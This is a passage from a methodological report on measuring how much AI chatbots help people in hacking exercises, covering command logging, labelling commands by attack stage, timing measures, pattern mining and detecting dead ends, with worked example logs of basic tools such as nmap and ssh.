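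Many terminals place invisible markers around pasted text so that the shell doesn't run it by accident, and recent versions of Bash turn this feature on by default. A terminal recorder that saves input will also save these markers, which identify the text a participant pasted. If the markers are missing, a researcher can use the keystroke log instead. A command that the participant recalled with the up arrow should keep its original label.

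Some commands need a mixed label, because participants often paste a command with a sample address and then replace that address with the real one. Recording how many characters they changed is more informative than assigning the command to one category.

An experimenter can log the number of characters in each paste, which would reveal a 90-character paste without storing clipboard contents such as passwords. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), an online experiment with AI assistants, allowed copying and pasting on the screens for written answers, and logged the field and character count of each paste. It blocked both on its task screens to discourage participants from using outside AI tools. Blocking would be a mistake in a hacking experiment, because a real attacker can paste freely and the AI system would seem less useful than it is.

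These labels record who issued a command, but not who thought of it. Tomas might read a command in the chat and type it out by hand. Or he might decide on a scan himself, ask the chatbot only how to write it, and paste the answer. So each command needs another label recording whether the idea first appeared in the participant's own messages or notes, in an AI reply, on a web page, or nowhere in the records. Matching the command's text against these sources helps, but a match is better evidence for some commands than for others. Almost any hacker might type `nmap -sV` and an address, whereas a long line with unusual options that exactly matches a chatbot's reply almost certainly came from that reply.

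GAMBiT and ASCEND kept much of the raw material for such labels, but neither lists the labels among its derived data, so the accuracy of this procedure with hackers is unknown. A trial could measure it by having two people label a random sample of commands from screen video without seeing the software's labels. The trial should report the errors separately for each group, because if the software recognises chatbot text more reliably than web page text, it will make the AI group look more dependent than the control group.

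### Why the control group needs the same detail

Researchers should record the control group's searches and the web pages they read as fully as the AI group's chats, because control participants also borrow ideas. If 60% of the AI group's commands match a chatbot's reply, and nobody has saved the pages that the control group read, the control group will appear to have thought of everything itself. A researcher might then conclude that AI makes people less independent, when it has only replaced one source of ready-made commands with another.

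Search records also help researchers check what treatment the control group received. Paskov and colleagues point out that so many everyday tools now include AI that it is difficult even to define a control group. Search engines, for example, now put AI-written summaries above their results. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) describes a programming experiment in which researchers told five of the ten participants not to use AI, including these summaries. One of the five opened a summary twice by mistake. The researchers kept this participant because they could tell that the person had only glanced at the summaries and seemed to find them unhelpful. They couldn't have judged this from a list of visited addresses.

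A browser's history would not have shown the summaries, because it contains the address of the results page but not what was on it. The same search may also produce a summary one day and none the next. The experimenters therefore need to save each results page as the participant saw it, along with the search terms, the links the participant opened and any text they copied. They should do the same for the AI group, to find out how much of its searching the chatbot replaced.

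Screen recording is a simpler way to treat both groups alike. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44 programmers each did one task with GitHub's Copilot assistant and another without AI. They could use the internet for both. With their consent, the researchers recorded every participant's screen, partly to check that they followed the rules. The recordings cover everything the control group read, but someone has to review the video.

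### The price of recording so much

Screen video is easier to store than to review. GAMBiT's second experiment produced 2.1 terabytes of data, or about 6.6 gigabytes per person per hour. At that rate, a trial with 157 participants, the number in Aguirre and colleagues' study, would produce around 8 terabytes if each worked for eight hours. That fits on one large hard drive, but one person would need more than seven months of full-time work to watch the 1,256 hours of video. It makes more sense to review a random sample, plus the moments where the other records conflict.

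Researchers can record a lot and still miss the data they need. Guarino and colleagues designed 37 automatic measures of bias, and two failed because they depended on search commands that the logs had not captured. IARPA's data sheet for the team's fifth study lists custom command logging on the participants' Linux machines. Running the whole analysis on two or three pilot sessions would expose such a gap in time to fix it.

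The hardest drawback of recording to estimate is its effect on the participants. Keystroke logging needs explicit consent, and people who know that researchers will read their messages may avoid basic questions that would make them look foolish, or requests that sound criminal. Even if the experimenters record both groups equally, this effect cancels out in the comparison only if it is the same size in both groups. Embarrassment about asking a chatbot for help affects only the participants who have one, so it would make the measured uplift too small.

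Questionnaires can interfere more directly. A participant who must write down what they are trying to do every hour may notice that it isn't working and give up on it sooner. If a chatbot already prompts the AI group to reconsider, the questionnaire will help the control group more, which again reduces the measured uplift. Thinking aloud could have a similar effect.

GAMBiT can't show how large these effects are, because it recorded everyone heavily. A trial could measure them by randomly assigning some people in each group to light recording (only commands, chats, searches and flag submissions) and the rest to full recording. Measuring how much the recording changes the uplift would take about four times as many participants as measuring the uplift itself with the same precision, and few trials could recruit that many. A small pilot could at least test whether heavy recording changes how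 many flags people capture or how long they take. Until someone has done this, it is safer to use light recording for everyone, with recorders that run silently in the background, and to collect hourly questionnaires and spoken thoughts only from a separate group whose results don't enter the comparison.

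## How are raw commands turned into stages of an attack?

A two-hour session can produce a hundred or more lines such as `ls` and `ssh guest@10.1.5.9`. Researchers have to work out which part of the attack each line belongs to before they can tell whether the AI group got further or moved faster. They clean the text, separate each tool from its options and arguments, merge the commands with events from the exercise platform, assign each action to a stage, and compute times from the result. The choices they make in several of these steps can create or hide a difference between the groups.

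### A short log, worked through

Suppose Tomas does a warm-up challenge before the main one. He has to find out what a server offers, log in with a guest account that its web page mentions, and find a hidden file containing the flag. The table merges his commands with the platform's events and counts time from the start of the challenge.

| Time | Recorded on | Entry | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Platform | Challenge started | |
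| 1:10 | Tomas's machine | `nmap` | Explore |
| 1:30 | Tomas's machine | `nmap --help` | Explore |
| 2:40 | Tomas's machine | `nmap 10.1.5.9` | Explore |
| 2:40 | Tomas's machine | `nmap 10.1.5.9` | Duplicate, removed |
| 4:10 | Tomas's machine | `curl http://10.1.5.9/` | Explore |
| 5:00 | Tomas's machine | `ssh geust@10.1.5.9` | Log in |
| 5:20 | Tomas's machine | `ssh geust@10.1.5.9` | Log in |
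| 5:50 | Tomas's machine | `ssh guest@10.1.5.9` | Log in |
| 6:10 | Server | `ls` | Find the flag |
| 6:20 | Server | `cat notes.txt` | Find the flag |
| 7:00 | Platform | Wrong flag | Find the flag |
| 7:30 | Server | `ls` | Find the flag |
| 9:30 | Platform | Hint taken | Find the flag |
| 10:00 | Server | `ls -a` | Find the flag |
| 10:10 | Server | `cat .flag` | Find the flag |
| 10:30 | Platform | Correct flag | Find the flag |

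The scan at 2:40 appears twice. Švábenský, Tkáčik and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments*, found a few such records among more than 26,000 commands from 313 students. They removed them because brief network failures had probably caused the same command to arrive twice with the same timestamp. Removing duplicates this way is safe if the timestamps are precise enough, but if the clock records only whole seconds, a participant who quickly presses the up arrow and Enter can produce a real repeat that looks like a duplicate. Cleaning should also leave typing errors alone. Tomas couldn't log in because of the typo `geust`, and a script that corrected it would leave two failures with no cause.

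Next, software splits each line into its parts. In `ls -a`, `ls` is the tool and `-a` is an option that includes hidden files. In `ssh guest@10.1.5.9`, `ssh` is the tool and the rest is its argument. EDURange does this automatically. Splitting the lines lets researchers count Tomas's three login attempts together even though he changed the username. Many commands begin with `sudo`, which runs another command with administrator rights, and a script that reads only the first word would record `sudo` as the tool every time. It would also miss every tool after the first in a line that passes output from one program to another. If a chatbot gives people long lines like this, the AI group will appear to use fewer tools than it did.

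The platform's events provide fixed points for dividing the commands into stages. *Process Mining Analysis of Puzzle-Based Cybersecurity Training* (Macak, Oslejsek and Buhnova, 2022) uses five events from KYPO: the trainee started the training, submitted a correct flag, submitted a wrong flag, took a hint, or viewed the solution. An uplift experiment would normally offer no solutions, and the chat log would replace most hints.

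Between flags, researchers have to set the boundaries themselves. Here, exploring ends when Tomas fetches the web page that mentions the guest account, logging in ends with his first command on the server, and the search ends with the correct flag. But the `curl` command that fetches the page fits both of the first two stages, because it shows Tomas what the server offers and gives him the username. *Evaluating Two Approaches to Assessing Student Progress in Cybersecurity Exercises* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021) assigned ambiguous failed attempts to the earliest step they resembled. The same rule puts `curl` under exploring. Any consistent rule works for a single log, but this one always makes the early stages look longer and the later ones shorter. If one group uses more ambiguous commands than another, the rule alone can produce a difference between them. Researchers can check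 for this by assigning those commands to the later stage and seeing whether the result changes.

### Measuring time and retries

With the boundaries in place, the twelve remaining commands reduce to three rows:

| Stage | Time in stage | Wait before first command | Commands | Longest gap between commands | Same tool again | Same command again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4:10 | 1:10 | 4 | 1:30 | 2 | 0 |
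| Log in | 2:00 | 0:50 | 3 | 0:30 | 2 | 1 |
| Find the flag | 4:20 | 0:00 | 5 | 2:30 | 1 | 0 |

Time in stage runs from the end of the previous stage to the end of this one, so the three times add up to the full 10:30. An equally natural definition would run from the first command in a stage to the last. Tomas's times would then be 3:00, 0:50 and 4:00, which leaves out 2:40. He spent most of that time reading and thinking, and in an uplift experiment participants would spend it talking to the chatbot. The second definition would therefore make the AI group look faster than it was.

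When a participant runs out of time partway through a stage, the time recorded for that stage is censored, meaning that the researchers know only that finishing it would have taken longer. Excluding these participants makes the stage look quicker than it was.

The last two columns measure retries differently and can give very different counts. *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2022) includes the log of a student trying to crack the password of a ZIP file. The student ran the cracking program 24 times in about five minutes with various options, entered nothing for four minutes, and then typed a correct command. Counting consecutive uses of the same tool gives 25 attempts, while counting consecutive identical commands gives only a short run. Among the 244 KYPO students in the 2024 study, the median longest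 run was 2 for identical commands and 6 for the same tool. The tool count is the better measure of struggle, though it also includes people who are using one tool properly for several things.

Švábenský and colleagues guess that the student with the ZIP file spent the four minutes finding help. In the 2024 study, they declined to set how long a student must be silent to count as inactive, because the student might be talking to the instructor, dealing with a technical fault or taking a short break. A chat log would resolve some of this uncertainty.

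The number of commands also means something different when AI is present. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (2023) describes a training system that chooses each student's next task partly by whether the student exceeded a limit on time or commands. Exceeding the command limit is a fair sign that a beginner working alone is struggling. An AI agent might enter as many commands in a minute without struggling, so a limit derived from unaided students would be misleading for the AI group.

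### Errors in the times

All these measures require the platform's and server's clocks to agree. If the platform's clock runs 25 seconds behind the server's, Tomas's correct flag appears at 10:05, five seconds before he opened the file that contained it. He then looks like he got the flag from a friend, even though he found it himself.

Participants also start at different times, even in the same room, so researchers should count time from each person's own start, as in Tomas's table. They still have to decide what counts as the start. If the AI group needs five minutes to log in to the chatbot before opening the challenge, counting from when they open the challenge leaves those minutes out.

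Pauses are a bigger problem because they inflate the time recorded for a task. In the 2024 study, the KYPO exercises usually lasted two or three hours, but the longest recorded time on a single task was almost 14 hours, probably because some students finished at home. In EDURange, where students could return to the work over the next few days, the longest was more than 75 hours. One such value can change the average a lot but barely affects the median. Fixed sessions avoid most of this problem. If participants may take breaks, the platform should record when each break begins and ends.

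Missing records are harder to notice. If Tomas's first three commands on the server never reached the central store, his login would appear to end at 10:00 instead of 6:10, and nothing in the table would look wrong. Macak and colleagues warn that incomplete data can distort the results and that this is seldom visible in the finished graphs, so researchers have to check for gaps before making them. Excluding every participant with a gap isn't safe, because it can undo the balance that random assignment created.

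### From many traces to one graph

A table of stages works when participants roughly follow the expected route. Researchers can find unexpected routes with process discovery, which combines many participants' traces (ordered sequences of recorded actions) into one graph.

The method needs three pieces of information about each record. The case identifies whose trace the record belongs to, the activity is what the person did, and the timestamp gives the order. For Tomas's first login attempt, the case is Tomas, the activity is `ssh` and the timestamp is 5:00. Macak and colleagues convert platform events, Bash commands and Metasploit commands to this form, so all three kinds of record can appear in the same graph. They also store each event's type and parameters, such as the address after `ssh`.

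The software then counts how often each activity comes directly after each other one. Macak and colleagues found that graphs called heuristic nets suited instructors' needs best. These keep an arrow from activity A to activity B if B usually follows A and A seldom follows B. The usual score is:

```
score = (AB − BA) / (AB + BA + 1)
```

The score for an arrow from A to B is (AB − BA) / (AB + BA + 1), where AB is the number of times B came directly after A, and BA is the number of times A came directly after B. If people went from scanning to logging in nine times and the other way once, the score is 8/11, or 0.73. If the counts are five and four, the score is 0.1, and the software leaves the arrow out because the order seems arbitrary. The 1 in the denominator lowers the score when there are few observations, so a sequence seen only once scores 0.5. Dropping low-scoring arrows makes the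 graph readable, but it can hide rare behaviour. A new method that the AI system made possible for one or two people may be the most important thing in the data, so researchers should also inspect the traces behind the dropped arrows.

Macak and colleagues examined fifteen training sessions of six games. Sessions had 4 to 20 trainees and lasted about two hours on average, and each trainee produced 53 to 150 events. One task's graph showed that every trainee had taken both hints and that two had then given up and viewed the solution. The same graph revealed a bug in the KYPO platform. When trainees who had viewed the solution entered the correct flag, KYPO returned them to the solution page instead of moving them on to the next task, which appeared in the graph as arrows from the correct flag back to the solution. Without the graph, an analyst counting views of the solution might have concluded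 that these trainees were confused. It is a nice demonstration, but the researchers did not test whether the graphs helped anyone analyse a session better, and all the games came from one team and one platform.

The software handled this amount of data easily, but people had trouble reading graphs with tens or hundreds of nodes. Macak and colleagues suggest starting with only the platform's events, then examining the commands for one task at a time. They also suggest using only the tool's name as the activity at first and adding arguments where they matter. In the main challenge, where Tomas spends his last twenty minutes on the wrong username, a graph of tool names would show him repeating `ssh`. If the activity includes the username, the graph also shows that he never tried another one. In a challenge with a single flag, the platform provides no boundaries for dividing the graph, so researchers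 have to divide it by their own stages.

Other tools start from the designer's expected solution and mark where each participant departs from it. In the 2021 study, Švábenský and colleagues gave 22 computing instructors two such graphs of the same student. One included every command, and the other left out commands that matched no step of the exercise. Six instructors rated the student higher on the shorter graph, and two thought the graphs came from different students. Discarding unmatched commands can therefore make participants look more skilled. Both kinds of graph can also mark a correct solution as an error if the designer didn't think of it. In an uplift experiment, that would penalise whichever group found more unusual solutions, which could well be the AI group. The designers can add these solutions to the expected ones as they turn up, preferably without knowing which group they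 came from.

### Labelling by attackers' tactics

Stages such as "log in" and "find the flag" are specific to one challenge. To compare challenges, or to relate an experiment to real attacks, researchers can use the labels in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) or lateral movement (getting from one machine to another), and a technique is a way of achieving that aim.

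*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 participants from the last two GAMBiT experiments, the simulated attacks on a company network. It counted 1,964 actions under 11 tactics. Reconnaissance made up 71% of the actions, followed by lateral movement, with 206 actions by 13 people. Only one person appeared to use persistence, which means securing continued access to a machine.

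These labels came from network alerts, not from commands. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a language model reads the alerts in order and keeps a running summary of the current action. The model classifies each new alert as a continuation of that action or the start of a new one. It then looks up descriptions in ATT&CK and chooses the tactics and techniques that fit each action, taking earlier actions into account.

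Hans and colleagues tested the labels against labels based on the attackers' own notes. When the network-based method reported a tactic, the notes usually supported it, but the method missed many tactics that the notes contained, including persistence and exfiltration (taking data out of the network). The traffic was encrypted, and much of what an attacker does on a machine never crosses the network. The single case of persistence in Kim's data may therefore reflect where the sensors were, and a command log would probably have captured more. The test is also less strict than it looks, because a language model labelled the notes too, and if both procedures made the same mistake, it counted as agreement.

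Kim and colleagues used the counts to test whether psychological test scores predict tactics. For each standard deviation increase in reflective thinking score, participants moved between machines an estimated 2.3 times as much relative to reconnaissance. An uplift researcher might want to compare the AI and control groups with the same kind of model, but the counts in this study varied 3.64 times as much as the model assumed. Such extra variation normally makes significance tests less cautious, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes theirs more so. A common rough correction would nearly double the margins of error, and none of their twelve links between a test score and a tactic would then pass the usual threshold for significance. Comparing how many people in each group ever used a tactic, and when they first did, would be less sensitive to a few participants who repeat the same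 action hundreds of times.

### Rules, human coders or language models

Labelling commands with fixed rules takes the least work. *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT* (2023) used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, to find 58 ATT&CK techniques in shell sessions. The same rules apply to both groups, and anyone can inspect them. But rules can miss context, because a rule based only on the tool cannot distinguish between its different uses. *LogPrécis* (Boffa, Drago and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker might use it to remove the owner's login keys before installing new ones (persistence), a firewall's settings (impact), or traces of the attack (defence evasion).

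Experts can label commands with attack stages by hand, but this is slow. Boffa and colleagues had three experts label 360 shell sessions, with about a fifth of the sessions in common, while two more experts helped with unclear cases and settled conflicts. They then used these sessions to train a language model that labels commands in context. The best version gave the right label 91% of the time but got the whole sequence of tactics right in only 67% of sessions, since a single error makes a sequence wrong. The model may be accurate enough to estimate how much of each group's work was reconnaissance, but it is much less reliable for claims about the order in which people attacked. The training sessions also came mostly from decoy machines on the internet, where many attackers are automated scripts, so they probably include few novices asking for help pages and misspelling usernames.

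General chatbots need no such training. *SoK* (2025), a review of decoy systems and language models, reports that GPT-4 labelled logs with ATT&CK techniques at 72.46% accuracy. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 was worse than Boffa's model, because there are far more techniques than tactics to choose from, and newer models may well do better than either. The instructions matter too. The prompt in *OntoLogX* (2025) asks for the tactics in a whole session and, where several apply, only those the model is confident about. That suits a summary of an attack, but it gives no times, and it encourages the model to omit the doubtful cases that an uplift researcher may care about most. (Labelling the participants' chats by language model is a separate task.)

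To check how far they can trust the labels, researchers usually have two coders label the same commands independently and count how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when one stage is much more common than the others. If two coders assigned labels at random in the proportions that Kim and colleagues found, they would still agree about 53% of the time, mostly because both would often choose reconnaissance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders agree on 80% of commands, kappa is (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.57, which indicates moderate agreement.

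The coders can then settle their disagreements, and the researchers can test the rules or the language model against the result. The sample should contain enough commands from the rarer stages, even if the researchers have to oversample them. A method that labels every scan correctly but mislabels half the privilege escalations would still score well overall, even though privilege escalation may be the stage where AI makes the difference.

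## What do command sequences reveal about strategy and dead ends?

After cleaning and labelling the commands, researchers can look for habits that many participants share. Association rule mining finds commands that tend to occur together, sequential pattern mining finds commands that tend to occur in the same order, and clustering groups participants who worked in similar ways.

### Rules, sequences and clusters

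An association rule has the form "if X, then Y". Suppose 20 participants attack a machine using Metasploit. Eight of them run its `search` command to look for a suitable attack (X), ten get into the machine (Y), and six do both. The rule "if a participant used `search`, that participant got in" has three measures:

```
support    = both / all traces          = 6 / 20      = 0.30
confidence = both / traces with X       = 6 / 8       = 0.75
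lift       = confidence / share with Y  = 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5
```

Support is the share of all traces that contain both X and Y. Confidence is the share of traces with X that also contain Y. Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all traces that contain Y. Half of all participants got in, but three quarters of those who used `search` did, so the lift is 1.5. If the lift were 1, knowing whether someone used `search` would not help predict whether they got in.

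Even a high lift doesn't show that searching helped, because better hackers may be more likely both to search and to get in. The rule also leaves out the order of events, so it would look the same if participants had run `search` only after getting in.

Sequential pattern mining keeps the order of commands. It finds sequences that occur in at least a chosen share of the traces, normally allowing other commands in between. If someone runs `nmap`, `ls`, `search` and `use`, the trace contains the pattern `nmap`, `search`, `use`. The process graphs described earlier count only direct successions, so they would connect `nmap` to `ls`. Allowing gaps is useful because hardly any two people type exactly the same commands. But every part of a frequent pattern is also frequent, so the software can return many near-duplicates. Researchers therefore often keep only closed patterns, which are not part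 of any longer pattern that occurs in the same number of traces.

To cluster participants, researchers first describe each one by a list of numbers, such as how often the participant used each tool. Density-based clustering treats each list as a point in space and groups points that lie in the same crowded region, with sparse regions separating the groups. It can leave some participants out as outliers, whereas some other methods assign everyone to a group.

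The result depends on how the software measures the difference between two people's command counts. Cosine similarity, a common choice, compares proportions and ignores totals. It would treat someone who ran `nmap` 4 times and `ssh` twice as identical to someone who ran `nmap` 40 times and `ssh` 20 times, although the second person may have struggled far longer.

### Patterns among 113 trainees

In their 2022 study, Švábenský and colleagues tried all three methods on 8,834 commands from 113 students and professionals in 18 training sessions, an average of 78 commands per person. In one type of training, 72 trainees used Metasploit to break into a machine and then cracked a passphrase. In the other, 41 trainees had to crack a ZIP file's password and didn't need Metasploit. Everyone could search the internet and take hints.

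To find association rules, the researchers treated each command as a separate record with four properties: the tool, its arguments, the application (Bash or Metasploit), and whether the gap before the next command was short, medium or long. The software found 51 rules for the first training and 50 for the second. Many were trivial, such as the rule that people who change folders with `cd` do so in Bash.

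Some of the less obvious rules are also weaker than they look. In the second training, 69% of commands without arguments had a low gap, compared with 64% of all commands. The researchers suggest that commands without arguments are easier and faster to use, but the lift is only 1.08, so knowing that a command has no arguments barely helps to predict its gap.

Another rule associated `nmap` with high gaps in 72% of cases. Here the researchers measured the gap from the first use of a tool to the first use of a different one, so it includes slow scans, repeated scans and time spent reading. They acknowledge that the rule could reflect either a difficult tool or a slow one.

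These rules also count commands rather than people, so a trainee who entered 300 commands has ten times the influence of one who entered 30. In an uplift experiment, a single agent that enters many commands could create a pattern that seems to describe the whole AI group. Since researchers randomly assign people, they should count how many people in each group show a pattern.

In the first training, trainees usually scanned the network and then used Metasploit, as the instructors expected. But most skipped Metasploit's `search` command and went straight to the right attack, and few displayed the attack's options before setting them. The platform offered hints about both steps, so the researchers think trainees had used them. In an uplift experiment, a missing search could suggest that the chatbot had named the attack, though an experienced participant might also skip the search.

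In the second training, most people needed two or three tries to connect over SSH. About a third listed files excessively, up to 17 times in one sequence, probably because they couldn't find the file they needed.

In the first training, 71% of trainees matched a pattern of seven Bash commands, then eight Metasploit commands, then five Bash commands. The researchers take this as confirmation that trainees seldom switched between the two. That doesn't follow if the pattern allows other commands in between, because someone who switched constantly would also match it after typing enough of both.

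When the researchers clustered the first training's 72 trainees by tool use, they got groups of 31, 14 and 5, plus 22 outliers. The group of 14 chose and configured the right attack in fewer tries than the others, but changed folders and listed files far more often. These trainees apparently did well at one stage and struggled at another, and an average over the whole session would not show this.

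In the second training, 13 people formed a single cluster and 28 were outliers. One outlier scanned the network with different programs from everyone else. Researchers should read such traces individually, as with the rare arrows in a process graph.

The researchers then clustered the trainees by five other measures: the number of Bash commands, the number of Metasploit commands, the average gap, how often a trainee changed a tool's options, and how often a trainee opened a help page. In the first training, this gave four clusters, which left out 37 of the 72 trainees. One cluster of six trainees had the most Metasploit commands, the shortest gaps and no use of help pages, which suggests trial and error. Significance tests confirmed that the clusters differed in commands and gaps, but the software had formed the clusters from those same measures, so the tests were likely to find a difference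 anyway. The new clusters hardly overlapped with the old ones, so a trainee's "type" in these results depends largely on what the analyst chose to measure.

The analysis also didn't connect the clusters to success, so it can't show which way of working was better. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) modelled the order of students' questions to an AI tutor and found three conversation styles that did correlate with completing challenges.

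An uplift researcher can avoid some of these problems by choosing the measures beforehand, clustering all participants without using their group, and then counting how many people from each group fall into each cluster. Rules need more caution because there are so many of them. If AI changed nothing and a researcher tested 51 rules for a difference between the groups, two or three would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researcher could search for patterns in half of the participants and test them in the other half, but each sample would be smaller.

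### Mistakes and pauses

Counting specific mistakes is simpler than mining for patterns, and the results are easier to interpret. Švábenský and colleagues did this in their toolset study of 50 trainees and 4,439 commands. (Some of these trainees are probably also among the 113, since the sessions took place on the same platform in the same period.)

The trainees ran `nmap` 240 times. They left out the target 14 times, turned off the port scan 13 times, tried to scan an address outside the sandbox 9 times, mistyped one digit of the address 8 times, and scanned a router 7 times. In Metasploit, some selected the wrong attack and tried to run it. Others set an attack's options before selecting one, ran an attack before setting its options, or entered the target's address where their own belonged. They ran the password cracker `john` 201 times, and their most common mistakes were leaving out the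 dictionary and giving a folder where the program needed a file.

The total number of mistakes would be a poor measure of uplift because some mistakes take much longer to recover from than others. Someone who leaves the address out of a command immediately gets an error message and can fix it in seconds, whereas someone who runs the wrong attack may not find out why it failed. A chatbot could eliminate every missing-address error without helping anyone get further into the network.

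Comparing first commands avoids the selection problem that affects later stages, because everyone starts in the same place and nobody has dropped out yet. Of the 50 trainees, 30 began with `nmap`, and half of those gave it a correct target. An uplift experiment could compare these shares between groups.

The typical trainee's median gap between commands was about 15 seconds, and the average gap was 1 minute 13 seconds. A few long pauses account for the difference. Gaps below 15 seconds occurred when trainees immediately recognised and fixed an error, but also when they didn't know how to use a command and were guessing. One trainee joined two options incorrectly and separated them seven seconds later, which looks like competence, but an analyst couldn't distinguish it from a lucky guess from the timing alone.

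Software can also check every command for errors. *Automated Feedback for Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that compares each command with files listing the valid syntax and the correct addresses for the exercise. It distinguishes five kinds of syntax error, such as an unknown command or an incorrect option, and two kinds of address error. It should catch both of Mira's mistakes, scanning without an address and scanning the wrong machine. It should also catch an option that a chatbot has invented, even though the Masaryk logs contain no error messages.

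The researchers tried the system with 58 students in two countries, 45 of whom completed a questionnaire. On average, students rated the error analysis 3.53 out of 5 for clarity, the lowest of four kinds of feedback. They complained that it reported errors where there were none and missed real ones. The graph of their progress also labelled some useful actions "unknown". The study measured students' opinions of the feedback but not its accuracy, so researchers using the system in an uplift experiment would have to check a sample of its results from each group.

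### Predicting who will fail

In a 2024 study, Švábenský and colleagues trained eight kinds of statistical model to predict which students would fail, so that instructors could help them in time. The data came from the activity of 244 students on KYPO and 69 on EDURange. The models used measures such as the number of commands per task, the longest run of identical commands, and the time between answers.

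A decision tree, which sorts students through a series of yes-or-no questions, did best on both platforms. On KYPO, it identified 87% of the unsuccessful students and 90% of the successful ones. Since only 63 of the 244 students were unsuccessful, it would flag about 73 students, of whom 55 would be unsuccessful and 18 would get an unnecessary visit from the instructor, which is a manageable number.

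The result is weaker as evidence about behaviour. The researchers counted KYPO students as unsuccessful if, for example, they had viewed the solutions to more than half of the tasks. Several of the 25 measures given to the models also recorded whether students had viewed solutions, so the inputs included part of what the models had to predict. EDURange has no solutions to view, so it is a fairer test. There the decision tree identified 90% of the unsuccessful students and 74% of the successful ones, but only 14 students were unsuccessful.

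The researchers also repeated the analysis with half of each student's log, and most models did only slightly worse. That is encouraging, but half of a log is not the same as half of a session, because students who give up early have short logs. Nobody knows during a live session how long a student's log will be.

An uplift researcher might want to use such a model to estimate whether participants who ran out of time would have finished with another hour. A model trained on unaided students would be unreliable, because a high command count means something different when participants have AI. Even a model trained on participants with and without AI would have no examples of work past the time limit, unless the researcher let some pilot participants continue.

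### A dead end that a log can test

Software can't recognise directly that a line of attack will never lead to the flag, but it can look for candidates for dead ends, using three conditions:

1. The participant makes several attempts at the same step, with identical or slightly changed commands, and all of them fail.
2. No attempt produces new information, such as an open port, a file name or a different error message.
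3. The participant doesn't change the target or the tool.

A candidate dead end starts with the first failed attempt and ends when the participant succeeds, learns something new, or changes the target or tool. If the session ends first, the dead end's length is censored. Researchers need return codes to tell whether a command succeeded, and its output to tell whether the participant learned something new. With only the Masaryk records, they would have to infer failure from repeated attempts, which is risky because people also repeat commands that work.

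A long run of attempts with one tool is alone only weak evidence of a dead end. Among the 244 KYPO students, the median longest run with one tool was six and the maximum was 37. At least half of the students therefore had a run of six or more, and since only 63 students were unsuccessful, at least 59 successful students must have had one. Researchers should use pilot data to decide how many attempts count as "several" before they see the results, and report whether a different number would change the comparison.

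Researchers should report both the number of attempts at a dead end and the time spent on it. An agent might fail 24 times in a few seconds and move on, while a person might start one hopeless password attack and wait an hour for it. A rule that counts failed attempts would miss the password attack, but a separate rule for single commands that run for a long time would catch it.

The running example shows a bigger gap in the definition. Tomas keeps trying to log in to the right machine with the wrong username. Software would flag him because every attempt fails in the same way, although he only needs to correct the username. Mira is much further from the flag because she is scanning the wrong machine, but software would not flag her, since her scans work and may even return new, though useless, information.

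To catch Mira, researchers need to know which machines lead to the objective. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* describes such a measure for a simulated company network, where 13 machines lay on the path to the attackers' objectives. The researchers assigned each command to the last machine whose name or address the participant had typed. Participants in the control group, who faced no planted triggers, directed an average of 67.8% of their commands at machines on the path. The average was 49.5% in the group with triggers, where the percentage also varied about twice as much between participants.

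That measure has the opposite weakness. Tomas would score 100% during his last twenty minutes, because the machine he can't log in to is on the path. An uplift experiment should report both repeated failures and commands aimed off the path, because AI could easily reduce the first while increasing the second, for instance by correcting people's syntax but sending them to the wrong machine.

People can also stay on the same line of attack while changing their commands. In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), a controlled experiment with 17 CTF players, participants tended to explore the same type of vulnerability repeatedly. In a web application, a player could try one kind of attack on page after page. Software that treats each page as a new target will split this one long dead end into many short runs and may flag none of them. The stage and technique labels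 described earlier could help join these runs.

Changing tools is not always a sign of progress either. Švábenský and colleagues summarise a study by Silva and colleagues of 11 professionals working on cybersecurity exercises, in which those who often switched tools submitted more incorrect answers. The third condition would end a candidate each time such a person switched tools, even if they had made no progress.

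### Two attempts to crack a password

The 2022 study prints the command histories of two students who had to crack the password of a ZIP file with the program `fcrackzip`. These histories show how much an analyst can infer from a log.

The first student, mentioned earlier, ran the program 24 times in about five minutes and often repeated combinations of options that had already failed. The runs came 14 seconds apart on average, close to the typical median gap among the 50 trainees, so timing alone would not have distinguished this student. The student then paused for 4 minutes and 20 seconds before entering the correct command, which names a dictionary file that doesn't appear in any of the earlier commands printed in the study.

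The second student began by asking for help pages, first under the program's Windows name, `fcrackzip.exe`, which doesn't work on Linux. After six tries in 24 seconds, the student paused for a minute and a half, then installed the program. Two minutes later, the student entered a correct cracking command on the first attempt.

Švábenský and colleagues suspect that both students found help. Both histories are consistent with this, since each student produced a working command that nothing earlier in the log led up to. But the logs don't record any help, and the second student may instead have used the program on Windows before, which would explain both the wrong name and the correct options. That student may also have spent part of the two minutes before the correct command on the installation.

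It is uncertain whether the first student really paused. The last command before the four-minute gap told the program to try combinations of characters one after another, which can take a long time, so the student may have been waiting for it to finish. The table below lists the main explanations for the gap and the records that could test them.

| Possible reading | Record that could test it |
|---|---|
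| The program was still running | The second hook, which records when each command ends |
| The student read a manual or web page | Browser log and saved pages |
| The student took a hint | The platform's events |
| The student used a graphical program | Screen video or a log of active windows |
| Another person helped | An observer's notes, or messages on the machine |
| The student took a break | Keyboard and mouse activity |

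Several of these explanations could be true at once. A researcher should also check whether each one explains the command as well as the pause. Waiting for the program would explain the four minutes, but not how the student learned to use the dictionary file. Reading or getting help would explain both.

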